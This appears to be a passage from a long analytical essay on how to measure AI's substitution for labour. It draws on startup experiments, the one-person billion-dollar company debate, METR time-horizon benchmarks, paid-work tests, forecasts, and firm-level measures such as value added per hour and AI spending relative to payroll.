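Random assignment avoids selection bias because chance decides which founders end up in each group. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment in a three-month online startup programme run by the business school INSEAD. Antoine Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* gives the details. All 515 startups received about $25,000 in credits and tools from AI companies, and weekly technical training. Each week, 255 of them also attended a one-hour workshop on how AI-native companies had reorganised their work, while the other 260 attended a standard entrepreneurship workshop.

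The experiment therefore compares two groups with the same tools, one of which learned more ways to use them. Over ten weeks, the startups in the AI workshops:

- found 2.7 more uses for AI, an increase of 44%
- completed 12% more tasks
- were 11 percentage points more likely to gain paying customers
- earned 1.9 times as much revenue
- said they needed 39.5% less outside capital, about $220,000 less

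Their demand for labour did not change. If their headcount also stayed the same, revenue per employee would have nearly doubled. But the experiment measured labour demand from the roles founders said they needed over ten weeks, not from payrolls, and they may have hired more or fewer people than that. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post that quotes the paper, explains that founders listed roles in their own words, and that the researchers removed invalid entries and sorted the rest by keyword. The result Buteau reports is for technical roles, which include engineering, product and design.

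The same applies to capital, since the $220,000 is a fall in what founders planned to ask for. The "no change" estimate comes from two groups of about 250 young firms, most of which probably expected to hire very few people in so short a time, so it could miss a modest effect in either direction.

Revenue at these startups was small. One that automated bid preparation without hiring technical staff went from no revenue to $40,000 in the ten weeks, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so the average is a poor guide to the typical startup's gain.

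Some of the startups used AI in place of paid work. One founder quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) made in a few hours what an outsourced team of developers used to charge $1,000 for. As with the airline and its call centre, neither the startup's headcount nor its list of planned roles would show this substitution.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that AI may first show up in the economy as a new class of companies that need less capital and fewer people than the firms they displace. The experiment supports the claim about capital, but it didn't track the startups' competitors, so it can't show that the startups displaced any firms.

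### Existing startups cut staff while new ones hire

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. It scored each startup on the tasks its staff did just before ChatGPT's release, by the share that generative AI could do, and then followed the startup's employment until 2025. The average startup had about 11 employees and a score of 31%.

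Employment fell by 8% at a startup whose tasks were fully exposed to AI. Junior staff and people doing routine work lost the most jobs. About half of those who left took around six months to find new work, and many accepted lower pay.

The 8% applies to a fully exposed startup, and hardly any startup is fully exposed. If the effect is proportional to exposure, a startup with the average score of 31% lost about 2.5% of its staff, or roughly a quarter of one person. A fall that small can be detected only in a sample of thousands of startups.

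Startup headcount fell within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly because people left. At large companies, generative AI mainly reduces hiring. If the result is right, startup headcount is one of the earliest signs of AI replacing workers, because it fell when most large employers had barely begun to use AI.

The speed is also a reason for doubt, because the technology hiring boom ended and startup funding fell sharply in the same year. Tim at Kintro's *Is AI taking software jobs or should we blame the Fed* argues that separating AI's effect from the downturn's would require startups with the same technology but different funding conditions, which do not exist. It adds that later reasoning models mattered more than ChatGPT's release.

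Gupta and colleagues partly address this by comparing more and less exposed startups that faced the same interest rates and were on similar paths before ChatGPT. The result holds when they exclude technology industries, or California and New York, and when they account for changes in venture funding. Founders who could code made the largest cuts, which fits an AI explanation better than a financial one. The more exposed startups may still have over-hired more, but that would probably have shown up in their hiring before November 2022.

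Output does not seem to have fallen. More exposed startups made 64% more contributions to GitHub, where programmers share code, and were 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales per employee. However, Gupta and colleagues could link only 20% of the startups to GitHub and 45% to sales records.

In combinations of industry and state that were more exposed to AI, the number of startups formed rose by 6%, while the average startup became 4% smaller. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the net effect on employment was close to zero, because the additional startups made up for the smaller teams. Average team size is therefore a poor measure of how many people AI has put out of work.

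Venture capital funds that specialised in exposed markets made 7% more investments after ChatGPT's release, and their first rounds were 12% smaller. Series A rounds at AI startups, by contrast, have been large. Falling costs seem to let founders start with less money, while investors compete to put large sums into the few startups that do well.

### The one-person billion-dollar company

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian in an interview that he and other technology chiefs had a betting pool on the first year in which a one-person company would be worth $1 billion. Fortune (2024) took this to mean a founder who reaches that valuation without hiring any employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he was 70–80% confident that it would happen around 2026, according to the website Meaning in the Age of AI. He expected it in trading,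 developer tools or automated customer service. Both men have a commercial interest in these predictions because their companies sell the technology that would make such a firm possible.

In June 2026, Bilanz's *Milliardenfirma mit einem Angestellten* (2026) still described a billion-dollar company with one employee as something that could soon appear. The closest candidate is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman's prediction has come through* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025, its first full year. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, used AI to write the software, make the advertisements and answer customers. He then hired his brother, and the company was on course for $1.8 billion of sales in 2026.

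Medvi had no employees in 2025, so its revenue per employee for that year is undefined. But many people worked on what it sold. Drug Discovery and Development reports that two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. The newsletter Health API Guy describes Medvi as one of many brands that looked almost identical and shared the same back-end services, and says that court filings point to a coordinated network of marketers, prescribers and pharmacies. AI probably replaced programmers, designers and support staff whom Gallagher would otherwise have hired or paid, but the doctors and pharmacists were on other companies' payrolls, as are the workers who make Apple's phones.

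Medvi's sales may not last either. Drug Discovery and Development reports that the US Food and Drug Administration sent the company a warning letter in February 2026 about the marketing of its drugs. Medvi says the letter went to an outside marketing agency instead, according to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*. In any case, the $1.8 billion figure is for sales, while the forecast was about valuation.

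Other candidates are much smaller. 新浪财经's *AI助力"一人公司"崛起* (2026) describes Ben Broca, who sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, has 10,000 paying customers and no employees, and expects about $10 million of revenue in 2026. A $1 billion valuation would be 100 times that revenue.

Maor Shlomo sold Base44, which builds apps from written instructions, to the software company Wix for about $80 million in June 2025, six months after its launch. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI called the one person company and three founders proved it* (2026) says he built it alone, though TechCrunch reported that it had eight employees by the time of the sale. Base44's profit in May was $189,000, or about $2.3 million a year at that rate. The price was about 35 times that annual profit, so by the formula above r was less than three percentage points above g, which means Wix was paying mostly for growth.

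A company could meet Altman's forecast without AI doing any work. The BP Prudhoe Bay Royalty Trust, which passed on income from an Alaskan oil field to its investors, was worth more than $2 billion in 2011 and had no employees, because a bank did its paperwork. Altman had a startup in mind, but the example shows that a high valuation with no employees is little evidence of who does the work.

A single record also depends on how many people start companies. If one solo startup in a million became worth $1 billion, 500,000 new ones a year would produce one such company every two years on average, and two million would produce two a year, even if founders were no more productive. Counts of many companies are better evidence. The Chinese article cites a Stripe analysis, which found that the number of one-person businesses on its platform with revenue above $1 million doubled between 2023 and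 2025, and the number above $10 million nearly tripled. Some of that growth may come from established businesses that moved their payments to Stripe.

### A price without a product

Some companies' valuations don't reflect the work their staff have done. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had ten employees when it raised money that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025, it had about 20 employees and a reported valuation of $32 billion. Its valuation per employee had more than tripled in seven months, from $500 million to $1.6 billion. The later figure is about 20 times what Facebook paid per employee for Instagram.

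The laboratory had no product or sales at either date, and it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors were paying for a small chance of an enormous success. For example, a company with a 10% chance of being worth $1 trillion in ten years, and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, is worth about $32 billion today at a 12% discount rate. If investors raised their estimate of that chance to 12%, the value would rise by more than $6 billion, or over $300 million per employee, with no change in the laboratory's work.

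Even startups with revenue can have valuations that bear little relation to it. *AI Startup Valuation* puts the valuation of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at 330 times its revenue. That multiple alone does not show whether xAI's staff were unusually productive or its investors unusually optimistic.

### Earlier booms

Valuations per employee have risen this way before and then collapsed. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes network equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company, at more than $550 billion. It had about 34,000 employees that year, so investors valued it at roughly $16 million per employee. By October 2002 that figure had fallen by about 90%, to below $2 million. Revenue per employee hardly changed, because Cisco's sales were $18.9 billion in both its 2000 and 2002 financial years and its workforce was nearly the same size.

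The boom of 2021 affected team size differently from the current one. Low interest rates made capital cheap, and startups spent it on hiring. The *State of Talent Report* (2026) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, describes the typical technology company of 2021 as hiring rapidly, with many layers of coordination and very specialised jobs. For example, The Information reports that Hyperscience, which makes invoice-processing software, hired heavily in sales and marketing before enough customers wanted the product, and later had to cut back.

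A bubble alone would therefore not explain why startups now raise more money with fewer people, but it can still distort the comparison. Teams that had grown too large in 2021 would have shrunk even without AI, so any measure that starts at that peak will show a fall in headcount and a rise in revenue per employee.

Investors have also changed what they reward. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, investors used to treat a growing headcount as a sign of momentum, which gave founders a reason to hire. Startups now judge their success by recurring revenue per full-time employee, according to MIT Sloan. Founders who want to raise money therefore have a reason to limit full-time hiring, for example by using contractors.

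## Forecasts from benchmarks compared with firm data

Founders can limit hiring to please investors, and a company can raise its revenue per employee without using AI. Benchmarks avoid these problems because they test AI models directly on a fixed set of tasks. Forecasters extend the trend in scores to estimate when AI will be able to do a given kind of work. The best-known trend comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

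### How METR measures a time horizon

METR summarizes a model's ability as its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for tasks that take a person two hours, and the figure does not mean that it can work alone for two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking a shell script out of four file names, takes about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

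METR timed the tasks by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

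AI models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

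Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If the gap is fivefold, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete about 87% of three-hour tasks, 74% of eight-hour tasks and 17% of tasks that take a working month (167 hours).

The last figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure for every hour of human work in the task. On that curve, the chance of success would halve with every additional 27 hours of work, and the model would complete only about 1% of month-long tasks.

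A model can reliably complete some tasks near its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that identified the tasks it always completed could hand those over completely, well before the model's average success rate looked high enough to replace anyone.

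### From 27 hours to a working month

If a time horizon doubles every d months, its length after t months is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A working month is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours. At that rate, horizons would reach a working month after 2.6 more doublings, or about nine and a half months, in September 2027.

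Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn the background to a job the way a new employee does.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same, that 27 hours is accurate, that a 50% success rate is enough, and that METR's human times are a fair measure of the work. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

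| Assumption | Horizon today (hours) | Doubling time (months) | Months to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November figures | 27 | 3.6 | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| Growth returns to the 2019–2025 average | 27 | 6.8 | 18 | May 2028 |
| The horizon is 2.3 times too long | 11.7 | 3.6 | 14 | January 2028 |
| Success must be 80%, with a fivefold gap | 5.4 | 3.6 | 18 | May 2028 |
| Experienced staff work 18 times faster than the people METR timed | 1.5 | 3.6 | 24 | December 2028 |

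The figure of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which calculates how far the horizons would shift if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as people differ from each other. It also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The figure of 18 comes from a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, in which outside contractors took 5–18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it.

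Because growth is exponential, the forecast date depends little on the starting point. Cutting today's horizon to an eighteenth of its length delays the forecast by only 15 months. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

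The trend could still mislead if hours are a poor unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth before 2025 may have come from this easier range, but growth did not slow afterwards. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Both are above the easier range, and they imply a doubling about every 3.7 months.

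Long tasks are a bigger problem because paying people to spend days on a test is expensive. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so it isn't comparable with earlier readings. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would mean doubling every eight months, less than half as fast as METR's estimate. The most likely reason is that the new tasks give lower readings, so the measured growth rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

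So far, progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026; doubling every four months would have brought it to 32 hours. Kwa and colleagues' central forecast for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, although they noted that the 2024–2025 trend pointed to 2027. As late as April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) extrapolated to month-long tasks in 2028.

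### Tests closer to paid work

METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check. Other tests use work that somebody paid for, or would have.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

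The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects. Each comes with the client's brief and files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 did so on 1.7%.

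By METR's formula, a model with GPT-5's horizon should complete about 20% of 11.5-hour tasks, roughly 12 times the share of freelance projects GPT-5 completed. Those projects include video, architecture and game design, where AI was much weaker than in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though with less reliable data. METR found that horizons grew at similar rates across fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The freelance scores are more than a year old and are weak evidence about today's agents, but they show how much a horizon based on software could differ from one for other paid work at the same date.

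OpenAI has also measured its agents on its own staff's work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of inference coding, the writing of software that runs finished models.

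The tasks were real, but staff chose which ones to hand over and presumably kept those they expected an agent to fail. The Rundown AI points out that the success charts exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's trend greatly exaggerates what AI can do at work. He finds that METR's method implies task lengths 33 times longer than those the same models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI. Compared with the best model of September 2026, the gap is 133-fold. For that model, Naam uses a METR task length of 26.7 hours, estimated from other benchmarks, which implies that OpenAI's agents complete tasks of only about 12 minutes 80% of the time.

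Differences in whose time is measured could explain much of this. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates probably refer to staff who know their own systems. If newcomers take 5–18 times as long, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours would count as a 15–54-hour task by METR's measure. A model with a 27-hour horizon should then succeed at 36–62% of such tasks, a range that includes OpenAI's 46%.

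Both sets of figures may therefore be right, but Naam's comparison is more useful for labour substitution, because a firm mostly pays people who already know its systems. A trend that started at 12 minutes and doubled every 3.6 months would reach a working month in October 2029. Naam doubts that it will grow that fast, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' trends predicted.

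Epoch AI tested six models more directly by giving them some of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why forecasters use benchmarks

Benchmark results are available earlier than firm data. METR typically needs a week or two to test a model, while many listed companies publish their headcount once a year. A lab can even test a model before releasing it, when no customer could yet have used it to replace workers.

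Benchmarks also give every model the same tasks, so the main confounders of revenue per employee can't raise a score. These are outsourcing, price rises, changes in interest rates and layoffs after a hiring boom.

But AI companies can train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models' horizons at the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning tasks, and AI companies were openly working on both areas. Solving one or two more tasks raised a model's horizon significantly. A company could make this gain without cheating, since many of its customers pay for coding.

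Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and models are easy to train by rewarding correct ones. Progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check, and METR's newest tests support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Deciding which supplier to trust or why a pupil is struggling is closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug.

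METR also found that AI agents did substantially worse on software tasks when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messy features, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If that holds for paid work, benchmarks may overstate AI's ability but be roughly right about how fast it improves.

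### What a time horizon leaves out

Someone has to check an agent's work, and the cost of checking can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, checking the result takes c hours, and the person does the whole task again if the agent has failed. The person then spends c + (1 − p) × t hours instead of t, which saves:

p × t − c

An agent that succeeds at 74% of eight-hour tasks saves almost four hours per task if checking takes two hours. If checking takes six hours, the agent saves nothing. On a month-long task with a 50% success rate, checking could take up to 83 hours before the agent stopped saving time. Checking is fast for a program with good tests and slow for a legal opinion, where a lawyer may have to read every case it cites. Two occupations with the same time horizon could therefore lose very different numbers of jobs.

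METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured people's time directly. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers one task and compares two AI models with each other, not with unaided work. Still, hours saved are a much closer measure of labor substitution than a success rate is.

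A firm must also buy the AI, reorganise its work and decide what to do with the saved time. Most large American companies had not completed these steps by 2025, and the claims office in the earlier example could keep all ten people if lower fees brought in enough claims. METR's chart does not measure any of these steps, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

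Even a count of work done by agents can be misleading. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Firm data already reflect the practical obstacles to automation. If checking AI's output takes too long, customers reject it, or nobody in the firm uses the tool, revenue and headcount stay where they were. Payrolls also cover every occupation, including those that have no benchmark. However, firm data come late and mix AI's effect with everything else that changed that year.

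### Five measures since 2023

The table compares METR's time horizons with four measures from earlier sections. The revenue figures for 2023 and 2024 are estimates based on growth rates. The solo application and young worker columns compare sectors or occupations exposed to AI with less exposed ones, and the last column covers the S&P 500 without the seven technology giants.

| | Longest time horizon | OpenAI and Anthropic's run-rate revenue | Solo-type business applications | Employment of workers aged 22–25 | Revenue per employee, other 493 companies |
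|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 minutes | About $2 billion | No lasting gap | Falling behind | Flat |
| Start of 2025 | 1 hour | About $7 billion | Gap open since 2024 | Falling behind | Flat |
| End of 2025 | 5 hours | $30 billion | Gap widening | 15% behind (July) | Flat |
| Latest, 2026 | 27 hours (November) | $105 billion (August) | Growth 27 points higher since early 2024 (early 2026) | 19% behind (June) | No full-year accounts yet |

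Young workers' employment weakened first, starting to fall behind in exposed jobs around the end of 2022. A year later, the best model's time horizon was still about four minutes. Such a model seems too weak to replace a junior programmer, so higher interest rates and the end of the technology hiring boom are more plausible causes of the earliest decline. However, time horizons may understate what early chatbots could do outside software, such as answering customers' emails.

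AI companies' revenue also rose before time horizons did. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, while METR's time-horizon estimate for the best GPT-4 model rose only from 3.5 minutes in March to 3.6 in November. Time horizons rose sharply in 2024, and solo applications pulled ahead in the second half of that year. Revenue per employee at ordinary large companies has not clearly changed.

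Time horizons have not predicted revenue consistently since then. Between late 2023 and early 2025, horizons grew about 17-fold and revenue tripled. During 2025, horizons grew about fivefold and revenue more than quadrupled. In 2026, horizons have again grown about fivefold, and revenue grew 3.5-fold by August. A forecast based on the 2024 relationship between horizons and revenue would have badly underestimated revenue in 2025.

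A lag could explain this, because the largest jump in horizons came the year before the fastest revenue growth. A threshold could also explain it. The suggestion by You and Bye that coding agents became good enough for much wider use in late 2025 implies that revenue jumps when a model reaches a certain level of ability, however fast that ability is growing. With only three intervals to compare, the data fit both explanations. They also fit the possibility that horizons and revenue are unrelated, since any two series that rise every year will appear closely related.

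Comparing occupations would give more evidence than comparing years. If benchmark progress predicts substitution, employers should cut hiring first in the occupations where scores rise fastest, and in other occupations as their scores catch up. Software engineering fits the first part of that prediction, with the fastest benchmark progress and some of the clearest signs of weaker junior hiring. But it also had the largest hiring boom in 2021, which could explain the weaker hiring. A better test will be whether junior hiring also weakens as scores rise in occupations that had no boom, such as accounting or law.

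### Forecasts of jobs and output

Few forecasters have turned AI's abilities into a specific number for jobs or output, and those who have disagree enormously.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu used estimates of the tasks AI could do to calculate that firms would find it profitable to automate about 4.6% of all tasks within ten years, reducing the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.66% in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment) over the decade.

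That forecast already looks low. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues gave answers implying that AI raised revenue per employee by 0.6% in 2025 alone, and they expected a further 1.8% in 2026. The comparison is rough because revenue per employee can also rise when a firm buys more equipment or services, and the executives may be too optimistic. But Acemoglu's estimate assumed AI's abilities in 2023, when the longest time horizon was a few minutes, and a forecast that holds ability fixed will be too low if ability grows quickly.

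At the other extreme, Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Nothing close to this has happened, even among young workers in exposed jobs, though the early end of that period has passed. The forecast runs until 2030, so it could still come true.

The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has fared better on jobs. For late 2026, it described turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers, while people who could manage teams of AI agents did well. This resembles Anthropic's shift away from junior technical hires. However, junior hiring had already begun to weaken when the scenario appeared, so the prediction took less foresight than it might seem. The scenario also gave no employment figure that could be checked.

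The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about the speed of AI research. It starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

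Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without AI. The company might still keep its researchers, since people and AI together might do better than AI alone. Headcount at AI companies could therefore keep rising, as it has at Anthropic, even if the forecast is right. If researchers' work does become unnecessary, AI companies' research payrolls should be among the first to shrink.

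## Measures closer to substitution

Four measures come closer to labour substitution than headcount or benchmark scores do: value added per hour, the labour share, AI spending relative to payroll, and the hours AI agents work for each human hour. Headcount can fall because the work went to an AI model, went to a contractor or stopped being done, and a model can score well on a benchmark without any firm using it. Each of the four measures removes at least one confounder of revenue per employee, but outsiders can rarely find all the figures they need for a single company.

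### Value added per hour

Replacing part-time staff with full-time staff raises value added per employee but not value added per hour. The hourly measure can also count people who work for contractors, as long as the calculation includes them on both sides:

value added per hour = (firm's value added + payments for contractors' labour) / (employees' hours + contractors' hours)

The table applies this to the earlier firm with 500 employees and the three ways its revenue per employee rose to $333,000. It also shows the labour share recalculated with the contractor's whole fee counted as pay.

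| | Before | Contractor | AI | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, including contractor's fee ($ million) | 70 | 70 | 64 | 117 |
| Hours worked (thousands) | 900 | 900 | 540 | 900 |
| Value added per hour ($) | 78 | 78 | 119 | 130 |
| Labour share, including contractor's fee | 71% | 69% | 47% | 43% |

Outsourcing no longer raises the measure. If the calculation includes the contractor's hours but not its fee, value added per hour wrongly appears to fall by a quarter. Higher demand still raises the measure, and so do higher prices unless the calculation adjusts for them.

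Companies do not normally publish their contractors' hours, so outsiders can calculate this measure only for whole sectors. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), calculates productivity growth by subtracting growth in total hours (employment times average weekly hours) from growth in inflation-adjusted value added. If a sector's value added grows by 4% while it employs 1% more people and each works 1% fewer hours, its productivity grows by about 4%.

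Sector figures include contractors' staff but count them in the contractor's industry. American statistics put temp agencies, cleaning companies and security firms under professional and business services, which the review classes as highly exposed to AI. When a factory outsources its guards, their hours therefore move into the exposed group, although AI has little to do with their work.

### The labour share

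When a firm replaces staff with AI, its labour share, the part of its value added paid to workers, should fall. Counting contractors' fees as pay nearly removes the effect of outsourcing on this measure, but a demand boom lowers it as much as AI does.

The evidence on firms that use AI is thin. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, cites a study based on the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey. In that study, firms that used AI tended to have higher labour productivity, lower labour shares and higher pay. These differences may have existed before the firms adopted AI, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

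American companies rarely publish their total payroll, so outsiders usually can't calculate the share. This should soon become easier because the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, will require listed companies to disclose the employee pay included in each main expense line for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026.

### AI spending relative to payroll

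This measure divides a firm's AI bill by what it pays its staff. In the example above, the firm that used AI paid $6 million for it and $30 million to its remaining employees, a ratio of 20%. The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey asks about AI expenses for the first time in its 2025 round. Only its 2023 results were available by mid-2026, so the 2025 results are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

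The best figures so far come from the expenses company Ramp. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (June 2026) reports monthly AI spending per employee, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the figures for October.

| Monthly AI spending per employee | June report | October |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |

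An American software engineer earns roughly $16,000 a month, according to *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026), so even the top 1% of companies spend less on AI per employee than an engineer earns. *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026) puts that spending in June at 40% of the full cost of a senior engineer, with scenarios for 2029 ranging from 41% to 230%. But Tunguz divides AI spending per employee, counting all staff, by the cost of an engineer. Most firms also employ lower-paid staff, so the ratio of AI spending to their actual payroll would be higher.

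Ramp's sample has several limits:

- **Customers.** Ramp's figures cover more than 70,000 American businesses that chose its platform. Of these, 56% paid for AI in July, while 22% of firms in a Census survey said they used it, as TechInformed reports. The two surveys also ask different things, since Ramp counts purchases and the Census Bureau counts use.
- **Type of firm.** Venture-backed firms spend a median of $76 per employee a month and firms owned by private equity $7. Firms with fewer than 25 employees spend $23, and those with 100 or more spend $3.
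- **The median.** TechInformed describes the median as that of firms that have adopted AI. If so, the typical Ramp customer, including those that buy no AI, spends even less.
- **What counts.** The total includes rented processors and access to models through programming interfaces, which a startup may need to run its own product. Lovable, the app-building startup, would spend about $74,000 per employee a month if 40% of its revenue went to AI companies.

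### Why spending does not show replacement

The top 1% of firms spend too much on AI for it to be mainly a replacement for labour. If all of the October spending had replaced labour at amkhal's multiplier of $12 of pay for each dollar of AI, the top 1% would have replaced about $1.5 million of pay per employee a year. If each employee costs $100,000, that is roughly 15 people for every person on staff. The median firm would have replaced about $2,400 per employee a year, or 2.4% of payroll.

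*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's spending data to Revelio's workforce records for 21,559 American firms. Headcount at heavy adopters of AI grew by about 10% over the two years after adoption, and entry-level headcount by 12%, while light adopters saw no statistically significant change. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) defines heavy adopters as firms in the top third for AI spending per employee in the first three months, which took only about $30 a month.

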